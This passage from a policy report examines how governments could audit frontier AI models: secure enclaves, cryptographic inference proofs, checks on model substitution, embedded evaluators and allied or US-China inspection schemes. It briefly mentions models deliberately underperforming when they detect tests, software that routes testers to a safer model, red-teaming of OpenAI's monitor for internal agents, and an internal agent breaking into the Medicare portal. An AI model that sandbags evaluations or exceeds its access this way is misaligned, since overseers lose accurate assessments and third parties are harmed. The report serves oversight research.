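The first trial, in 2024, involved Anthropic, UK AISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of secret questions. The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Computation took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

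This tested the procedure without putting any secrets at risk. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the main goal of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

In 2025, Schnabl and three colleagues at Cambridge ran three safety and knowledge tests, with 500 prompts from each, on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, inside an Amazon enclave. The enclave had no graphics chip and little memory, so they had to compress the model. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed version on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. The researchers expected a version on suitable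 graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use.

Compression also affected the results. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, which could also take longer inputs. An inspector who tests a compressed copy may therefore underestimate what the full model can do.

In August 2026, Google put one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unpublished prompts on subjects including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran a second test with prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The institute did not see the model's weights, and Google did not see the institute's prompts.

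*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's announcement of the trial, calls the model "frontier class", but Flash Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025. Google has not published its size. It ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so at one byte per parameter it probably had no more than 80 billion parameters. Larger models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues have not yet tried that setup, in which the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

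Their report describes other gaps. Google could not remove all its proprietary software from the test in time, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system either. Google's own services signed and checked the attestations, and Google owned the model and the cloud. A suspicious foreign government would probably insist on a different cloud company and an independent check.

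The participants published no test scores, so the trial is evidence about the secrecy method but not about whether Gemini is safe. They also wrote the report on the trial themselves. NIST, the U.S. standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners.

An enclave would not improve a badly designed test. If the institute asked 500 easy questions, or the model deliberately performed poorly because it detected a test, the result would be worthless even though the chip attested to it. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than open-ended investigation, because a tester who found something odd would need both sides' approval before running a new program to explore it.

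### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A cryptographic proof lets an inspector check a calculation without trusting the machine that did it. The lab first publishes a commitment to its weights, a value that hides the weights from outsiders and prevents the lab from substituting different ones later.

Imagine a model with just two secret weights, 3 and 4. Each question is a pair of numbers. The model multiplies the first number by the first weight and the second by the second weight, then adds the results. For the question (2, 5), it calculates:

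3 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 26

As its commitment, the lab publishes 2 raised to the power of each weight, which gives 2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16. When the lab later claims that the answer is 26, the inspector calculates:

8² × 16⁵ = 67,108,864 = 2²⁶

The exponent matches the answer, so the lab must have used the weights it committed to. The inspector needed only the question, the answer and the two published numbers. If the lab had switched to a model with weights 3 and 3, the answer would have been 21, and the check would have failed.

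In this toy version, anyone can work out that 8 is 2³. Real schemes of this kind use enormous numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, which makes the powers practically impossible to reverse. They also mix in random numbers so that nobody can test guesses about the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that the statement it proves is true. It cannot hide what someone can learn from the model's answers. Two well-chosen questions would be enough to work out both weights of the toy model. A real model has far too many weights for that, but a competitor can still train an imitation on its answers.

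Large models need a more complex method. The lab's computer records every step of the calculation and encodes the record so that one false step causes errors throughout the encoded version. The inspector's computer then checks a few random places in that version. In Sable, a system that Solberg built for the company MoonMath.ai, a false proof has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of passing, under standard cryptographic assumptions (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026).

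### How close are the proofs to frontier scale?

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took less than 15 minutes to prove that an answer came from a model with 13 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The figures below come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

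| System | Largest model tested | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Less than 15 minutes per answer | 2.4 seconds (7-billion model) | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | At least 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in large batches | 17 seconds | Yes |

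The checking time for zkLLM comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which timed it on a smaller model.

An older system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve would be more than 5,000 times faster, at about nine seconds, though the two teams may have used different hardware.

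FlashProve comes closest to frontier scale in parameter count. Labs don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Trask and colleagues write that frontier models have passed a trillion parameters. FlashProve's text limit is more serious, at only 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. UK AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens in one simulated attack. Even without that limit, FlashProve would need more than 10 days on one chip to prove a run that long.

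Proofs are also expensive. Making one takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as normal software needs to read the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its version of the model. A lab could not afford this for every customer, but it could for a random sample of replies. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add roughly 7% to 10% to the computing bill.

Both systems' proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one customers normally use. Ordinary AI software uses approximate decimal arithmetic, and tiny rounding differences can change the next word. The proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic instead. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. A full match is unlikely because, in Solberg's account of the tests, the two versions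 disagree on about 7% to 9% of tokens. At 7%, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in 1,000 attempts.

To use such proofs, a lab would have to serve customers the whole-number version of its model or accept a looser check. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model was 8.3% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. When serving many users at once, it produced text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed version. Those losses may be acceptable for an inspection, but it would be hard to persuade a lab to accept them permanently.

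Sable in its current form is unsuitable for closed models because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose them. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to make a proof might also leak information. Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in Claude.

Researchers have also begun work on proofs that might one day show how a lab trained a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested the idea on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Each measurement covered a challenge of only 512 tokens, while training a frontier model takes trillions.

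### Is the tested model the one in use?

A lab could pass an inspection with one model and then serve customers another, either for an innocent reason, such as a routine update, or to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways to cut costs that a customer would struggle to notice, including a smaller model, heavier compression, a shorter memory of the conversation and less time spent reasoning.

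The simplest safeguard is for the lab and the inspector to calculate and record a hash of the weights during the test. If the lab later changes even one weight, the hash will change. But a dishonest lab could report the old hash while running a new model, so the inspector also needs evidence of which weights the servers have loaded.

Schnabl and colleagues would get that evidence from enclaves. Their system puts the hash of the audited model and its test result in a public log. When a customer starts a session, the enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the logged one and stops if they differ. Each reply carries a signed statement that links it to the audited model. This is convincing in principle, but the lab would have to serve its customers from enclaves, and the researchers have tried it only with an eight-billion-parameter model.

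A lab could adopt signed logs much sooner. Each time it changed a model on sale, it would record the date, the new hash and the settings, and sign the entry. Each entry would also contain the hash of the one before it, so the lab couldn't change old entries undetected after giving an inspector a copy. The lab could still write a false entry, but it would be making a specific claim that a regulator could check, not giving a vague assurance. The European Commission can fine a provider for giving it false information.

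The settings in the log should include the model's standing instructions and filters, which a lab can change without changing the weights. If an inspector deliberately tested a version without safeguards, the log should record the same weights with the filters on, so the inspector can confirm that nothing else changed.

#### Random checks

Inspectors can check the log by choosing servers at random and calculating the hashes on the spot. If 5% of a lab's machines were running an unapproved version, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The lab must submit its log before it learns which machines inspectors will choose, or it could correct those machines first.

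By the same arithmetic, if a lab used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, an inspector who demanded proofs for 300 random replies would have a 95% chance of catching it. Anthropic suggests this kind of use of FlashProve by evaluators who want to know whether the model they tested is the one on sale, and by regulators who allow only approved models.

Proofs may need less computation if they check only part of each calculation. Song has proposed such a system for models that run on ordinary software. If half of the calculation is wrong, 20 random checks would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing every error. Smaller changes are harder to catch, and with the default settings a lab could get just under half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Song's fullest demonstration took 450 seconds on a model with 600 million parameters. Nobody has proved that this version keeps everything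 secret.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* uses a faster method, in which the lab commits to a record of the calculation in about six milliseconds and then reveals a random path through it. The method is a poor choice for closed models because the path includes some of the weights, and repeated checks would expose more and more of them.

An inspector can open an anonymous customer account, repeat test questions and compare the answers, all without special technology. A big change in the scores would be a good reason to investigate. Small changes are harder to interpret because the same model can give different answers to the same question. Brundage and colleagues write that researchers still need to establish how well such black-box comparisons can detect changed weights.

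All of these methods start with a model the lab has declared. They would not have helped Australia discover the internal OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because nobody outside the company knew there was anything to check.

### What would source code add?

Behavioural tests show what a system did when it was tested, while source code can show what it would do in situations testers didn't think to create.

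In 2015, American regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI lab could similarly write software that sends requests from known testers to a safer model. Testers using their usual accounts would see nothing wrong, but someone reading the code that directs the requests might find the special treatment quickly.

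Source code can also reveal honest mistakes. Suppose a filter has half a second to check each answer, and the software releases the answer if the filter is too slow. A tester might send thousands of requests on a quiet day without seeing the fault, but an engineer could find it by reading a few lines of code and confirm it by slowing down the filter. The code would also show which of an agent's actions the lab records and who can switch off a safeguard, but an inspector would have to ask staff and check logs to learn whether anyone had switched one off.

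Reading the code would reveal much less about the model itself, because its knowledge and behavioral tendencies are stored in the weights. An inspector who wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon should test the model.

Most safety questions concern a small part of a lab's code, so an inspector could ask only for the files that control filters, logging and request routing, and leave out those that make training efficient. The lab could show the requested files in a reading room on its premises, on a machine that cannot copy or send anything. The inspector would then compile the files and check that the hashes match those on the lab's servers.

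### Can a foreign inspector trust American chips?

The enclaves in these trials used chips or security systems from Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon, all American companies. A foreign inspector has to trust that the manufacturer has protected its signing keys and has not helped anyone fake an attestation. There is no public evidence that a manufacturer has helped the U.S. government fake one, but an inspector from a rival country would want stronger assurance.

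Trask and colleagues argue that a manufacturer could not easily alter a chip's secret, low-level software to deceive one particular inspector, because that software is the same for every user. But the manufacturer also issues the certificates that identify genuine chips, so it could in theory certify a fake chip and deceive a single inspector without changing anyone else's chips.

A more ordinary danger is that whoever holds the machine can attack it physically. Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the protection it promises for the H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to the memory could extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The inspector's questions are therefore at more risk if the enclave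 is in the lab's building, and the lab's weights are at more risk if it is in the inspector's country. A data centre run by a third company would be fairer to both.

An inspector could run the same test on chips from two manufacturers and compare the results. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes a false result harder to produce but puts the weights and questions in two places, so a flaw in either chip could leak them. The choice of chips is also limited. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to a company video transcribed by the programmer Simon Willison. Song writes that the usual attestation methods do not extend to Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPU chips, so an enclave test on an Nvidia chip might not reproduce exactly what some customers get.

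Zero-knowledge proofs would suit a distrustful government better, because it could check them at home on any computer without trusting the chip that ran the model. It could also write its own checking software from FlashProve's published specification. Until such proofs work for long tasks on full-size models, the government could repeat part of an enclave test through an anonymous customer account, using questions it was willing to reveal. If someone had faked the enclave's result, the two sets of scores would probably differ.

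## Which auditor could both Washington and its allies accept?

Secure chips and cryptographic proofs can protect a model's weights during an audit, but somebody still has to choose the tests, run them and report the results. American officials want to keep dangerous capabilities away from adversaries. Allied governments want to hear about a dangerous model even when the news embarrasses an American company. Four designs might satisfy both:

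- American review first: U.S. agencies test a new model alone, then pass the results or the model to allies.
- Joint teams: American and allied government testers examine the model together.
- Mutual recognition: each government accepts the others' test results in place of its own, as aviation regulators do.
- Shared private auditors: several governments approve the same private auditors and accept their reports.

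### The network of national institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice.

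American, British and Singaporean testers led the network's first joint exercise in November 2024. They tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that anyone could download, so they needed no special access. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which is a problem for any government that wants to rely on another's tests.

After a second exercise in February 2025, the network tested AI agents in a third, published in July 2025. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third exercise, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the AI Office helped run the cybersecurity tests. One lesson was that agents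 can mishandle sensitive data even when no one is attacking them. UK AISI names nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

These exercises improve testing methods, but they do not clear models for release, and the network cannot require a lab to provide a model. Some members have also made bilateral agreements. In May 2026, Britain and Australia agreed to share information on frontier capabilities and allow staff exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The agreement could not help Australia discover the breach because the institutes can share only what they know.

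Canada and South Korea have taken a small step towards mutual recognition. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) describes a plan to support "interoperable" standards for evaluating frontier AI, but the plan does not commit either country to accept the other's results.

### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Sam Altman each promised that their companies would admit embedded evaluators. These are outside testers who work inside a developer and have continuing access to its models and staff.

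Anthropic began with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on Reuters, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

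| Evaluator | Lab | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff the team meets |
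| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

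Foreign organisations can evidently do this work. Apollo was founded in London, and Anthropic is arranging evaluations with Faculty, a London company now owned by Accenture, which is incorporated in Ireland. So a private British team could work inside an American lab in the same autumn that the British government was struggling to get a model from one. But none of these arrangements appears to entitle a foreign government to the full reports, and an order like the June directive could immediately exclude foreign staff.

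Evaluators have already produced some results. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. Separately, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a pilot earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot is a useful model for an auditor that several governments might share.

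### The White House accord and state laws

The accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September also calls for outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

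According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint the auditor or specify how to test. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not restrict the auditor's nationality, so a company could choose a British or Japanese auditor. The text also does not require the company to show the report to any government. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its November agreements.

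State law could make audits compulsory. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators took part. As signed, it did not require them to hire an auditor. A 2025 Illinois bill would go further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the law nor the bill appears to require that these evaluators or auditors be American.

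A U.S. state cannot waive federal export controls, so a foreign auditor acceptable to Illinois might still need a federal licence to inspect a model's weights. The Constitution also requires Congress to consent to a state's agreements with foreign powers. State laws could therefore produce audit reports that allies could read, but they are a poor basis for a treaty-like arrangement.

### How much assurance would an ally need?

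A foreign government could use the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from Brundage and colleagues to see how much someone else's auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself is true |
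| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | The sampled systems and records are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat |

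A dangerous finding from an AAL-1 audit can justify a warning, however limited the auditor's access. A clean AAL-1 result is much weaker evidence, because the auditor depends heavily on the company's account and may see only one system.

AAL-2 is probably the minimum for an ally that wants to rely on a clean result, for example before using a model in hospitals. At this level the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads records of release decisions, interviews staff, and checks that the tested model is the one in use. But an AAL-2 audit can miss a model that the company has not disclosed. For assurance about internal systems like the agent that entered the Medicare portal, an ally would need AAL-3, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any part of the company.

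AAL-4 is meant for parties that expect cheating, so allies would seldom need it. Neither of the top two levels is achievable yet.

The levels measure how much an auditor has to trust the company, but a foreign government must also trust the auditor. It might reasonably prefer an AAL-2 audit that its own staff took part in over a one-page American summary of an AAL-3 audit.

There is a precedent for accepting only shallow checks from other countries. About 30 countries, including the United States, recognise one another's security certificates for computer products, but since 2014 they have generally recognised only those issued at the lower levels of scrutiny.

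### Comparing the four designs

The scores below are judgments about how each design would work with the laws and staff available in late 2026. They use the five criteria for a legitimate auditor.

| Criterion | American review first | Joint teams | Mutual recognition | Shared private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Weak: labs take part voluntarily, and allies have no right to results | Fair: a written agreement could settle access | Weak: no agreement exists | Weak: access depends on contracts |
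| Independence | Fair: separate from the labs, but not from U.S. policy | Strong: each government can check the other | Fair: depends on the government that tests | Weak while labs choose the auditors |
| Competence | Fair: strong on hacking, with a small civilian centre | Strong: combines the best government testers | Weak: many countries have little capacity | Fair: skilled people, but few of them |
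| Secrecy | Strong: the fewest foreigners see the model | Fair: more people, all of them vetted | Strong: one country's testers see each model | Fair: contracts and separate teams |
| Accountability | Weak: the review standard is secret | Fair: two governments answer for the result | Fair: each government answers only to its own voters | Weak until governments can withdraw approval |

#### American review first

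This design is closest to current policy. The U.S. framework tests models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). An ally that received the results would learn little about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Allies also can't judge what a pass means while the framework is unpublished.

CAISI also works on other dangers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre, which the government has renamed CAISSI. Models often answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. An ally would need to see at least some of them to judge the results, but sharing them would make a leak more likely.

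#### Joint teams

Joint teams are the easiest way to avoid this problem, because both governments know what they tested. The United States and Britain already tested two models together in 2024. But a lab might accept only American testers and one or two allied teams, not testers from 30 countries, and the excluded governments would still have to rely on someone else's report.

#### Mutual recognition

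Aviation offers a mature example of mutual recognition. Under an agreement in force since 2011, American and European regulators accept much of each other's work when they approve aircraft, and they focus their own checks on new designs and on points where their rules differ.

Each regulator keeps the right to conduct its own review. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator did so and let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, about two months after its American counterpart. AI testers do not yet have comparable standards. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to ensure that people could learn much from results outside the specific settings of a test.

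Recognizing shared audits would save governments a lot of work. If 10 governments each commissioned an AAL-2 audit of 10 leading developers, that would take 100 audits and cost at least $100 million. Sharing one audit per developer would cut this to 10 audits and about $10 million, which is still as much as CAISI's annual budget.

#### Shared private auditors

Medical device regulation offers a working precedent. Regulators in the United States, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Japan jointly run a programme in which an approved private firm audits a manufacturer once, at the manufacturer's expense, and all five can use the report. The U.S. regulator accepts these audits in place of its routine inspections but can still inspect a factory when it has a reason to. An AI version would likewise have to let governments withdraw an auditor's approval and conduct their own investigations.

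### What would have changed in 2026?

| Design | The Medicare breach | The June cut-off | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American review first | Probably nothing, since the agent was internal | Allies could have learned the reason for the ban | Britain could have had a fixed date for access |
| Joint teams | Probably nothing | Allied testers could have checked the flaw, if exempt from the ban | Britain would have tested the model before release |
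| Mutual recognition | Nothing | A foreign second opinion, with no power to stop the ban | Britain would have relied on an American result |
| Shared private auditors | Possibly earlier discovery and notice | An independent account of the flaw, unless the ban excluded the auditors | Both governments could have read the same report |

The designs would have made the most difference in the dispute over Mythos 5.1. With a joint team, Britain would have had the model before 1 September. Even a strict rule that reserved the 30 days from that date for American testing would have let British testers start on 1 October, whereas the actual rule had no published end date.

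An American review alone would not have prevented the June cut-off, because the government had reportedly already tested and approved Fable 5. Testers from two countries might have agreed sooner on how serious Amazon's finding was. But Washington could still have imposed the ban, since none of these designs removes a government's emergency powers.

Only an auditor inside OpenAI had much chance of spotting the Medicare breach before OpenAI did. An evaluator with access to agents' logs might have found it in June or July and could have pressed the company to tell Australia sooner.

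A law could also have shortened the delay. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving internal models. Under such a rule, U.S. officials could have told Australia in August if the breach had counted as critical. The bill would also require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on catastrophic risks from internal models. Allies would benefit from these reports only if the department were allowed and willing to share them.

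### A 30-day test, step by step

The following schedule is an illustration that no government has adopted. It fits a short American head start and a joint team's work within the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 allows. It assumes that an American lab has finished a hypothetical model and that the ally is Britain.

| Days | Who can use the model | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
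| 1–10 | CAISI and the National Security Agency. UK AISI knows only that testing has begun | Software flaws, to the software's maker and U.S. cyber defenders |
| 11–24 | Named UK AISI testers join, using the lab's servers. A private auditor checks the lab's release records | Urgent flaws, to cyber defenders in both countries. The Americans share their unclassified results |
| 25–27 | The same people | Draft findings, to the lab, which may correct errors and request redactions |
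| 28–29 | The same people, for repeat tests | Unresolved disputes, to a three-person panel |
| 30 | The lab may begin its release | Each government publishes its conclusion and lists what it could not test |

Before day 1, the lab records a hash of the weights and the model's settings. If the lab changes either in a way that could affect the results, the testers repeat the relevant tests. If the change is large, the schedule restarts at day 1.

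Suppose that by day 24 the American team has tried 50 times to get instructions for a biological weapon and failed every time. The British team, using a different method, has succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts. Both teams then try both methods on the same version of the model. If the British method works again, the Americans have no factual reason to dispute the result, and the lab can repair the safeguard before release.

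The panel has one American member, one British member and a chair whom both governments chose before the test. It rules on disputed facts and redactions, but each government decides for its own country whether the risk is acceptable, so Britain could advise its hospitals not to use a model that the United States considered safe. If the panel can't settle a factual dispute within two days, both governments publish their results and explain why the results differ.

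The schedule gives British testers 14 days, or 10 working days. That is longer than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a week or less), but half the 20 working days in the European code of practice. To get 20 working days, the British would have to start on about day 3, leaving the Americans almost no head start. The two governments could extend the window for an unusually capable model, but only if the lab agreed, because the American review is voluntary.

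### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a lab for income has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

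The Enron scandal is a well-known warning from accounting. In 2000 the energy company paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and it collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Companies still paid their own auditors after the scandal, but Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client and created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms.

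Evaluators that use their own money avoid part of the problem. They still need the lab's permission to enter, and Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Governments could address both weaknesses by having labs pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to hire and assign auditors. Labs could no longer choose a lenient auditor or threaten to stop paying a strict one.

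### Could a tester be a spy?

American officials have good reason to take this risk seriously. In 1999, American newspapers reported that U.S. intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

An allied government could promise to keep its testers separate from its spies, but the promise would be hard to verify. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre, an obvious partner for UK AISI, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. More practical protections include a list of named testers, an American right to reject individuals, and testing on the lab's servers with American monitoring. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes another, which bars METR's embedded team from sharing its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

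These measures protect weights and trade secrets better than they protect knowledge of software flaws, because a tester can remember a flaw and describe it to a colleague at home. The main protection against that kind of leak is the American head start.

### Would allies just be taking Washington's word?

Under a pure American-first design, allies would largely have to take Washington's word for what an audit found. U.S. officials could classify an awkward result or describe it vaguely, and an ally would have no evidence to support an objection. Fist and colleagues generally favour public disclosure, but they accept that some especially sensitive information may be suitable only for the U.S. government. Allies should therefore expect gaps even when American officials act in good faith.

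Giving the ally a right to repeat some of the tests would help. Suppose the Americans report 100 results, of which 20 are wrong. If the ally repeats 10 at random, it has about a 90% chance of selecting at least one wrong result. With only five wrong results, the chance falls to about 42%. Repeating a sample is therefore likely to expose a careless or widely misleading report, but likely to miss a single false result on the most important question. The ally should also choose some of the tests itself, starting with those for the dangers that worry it most, and keep a few of its own questions secret from both the lab and Washington.

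## Could China or a world body inspect American labs?

No existing agreement lets China or an international body inspect an American AI lab. China also lacks the EU's main source of leverage, because the leading American labs don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. Chinese inspectors could enter an American data centre only if the U.S. government agreed, and it would want something in return.

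### How does inspecting a rival differ from inspecting an ally?

Britain tests American models mainly to find out how dangerous they are to the people and companies that will use them. China would care more about whether American labs were secretly building something an agreement had banned, and the United States would want to know the same about Chinese labs.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government would accept such inspections unless it could inspect the other's sites. Equal access could still pose different risks to the two countries. If American labs are ahead, Chinese inspectors could learn more from them than American inspectors could learn from Chinese labs. For China, the risk is that a full list of its data centres would help American officials look for smuggled chips.

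Each government would also have to assume that the other might cheat and that some inspectors were spies. When UK AISI tests a model, it can usually take the lab's word for which model it is. A rival government would want to check with its own equipment, or with equipment that engineers from both countries had taken apart and examined. The host country would want that equipment to reveal as little as possible beyond the answer to the agreed question.

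Rivals would therefore mostly check limits they can measure, such as how many chips a country has or how much computing went into training a model. They would learn little about whether a product is safe. An American lab could stay within every limit and still sell a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first conversation in September, during trade talks in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry places the dialogue within the trade negotiations. This arrangement puts AI regularly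 on senior officials' agenda, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue.

On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
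|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence." Researchers normally use the term for systems far more capable than people, so the American text may sound more ambitious than it is.

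Neither passage defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment manager Stephen Wu asked whether the term covers a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash, and who would answer the hotline. If an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese power company, the way OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, American officials could still use the channel to explain that they had not ordered an attack. But they would have to know about the break-in first, and Beijing could not check the explanation.

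#### Did the November exchange take place?

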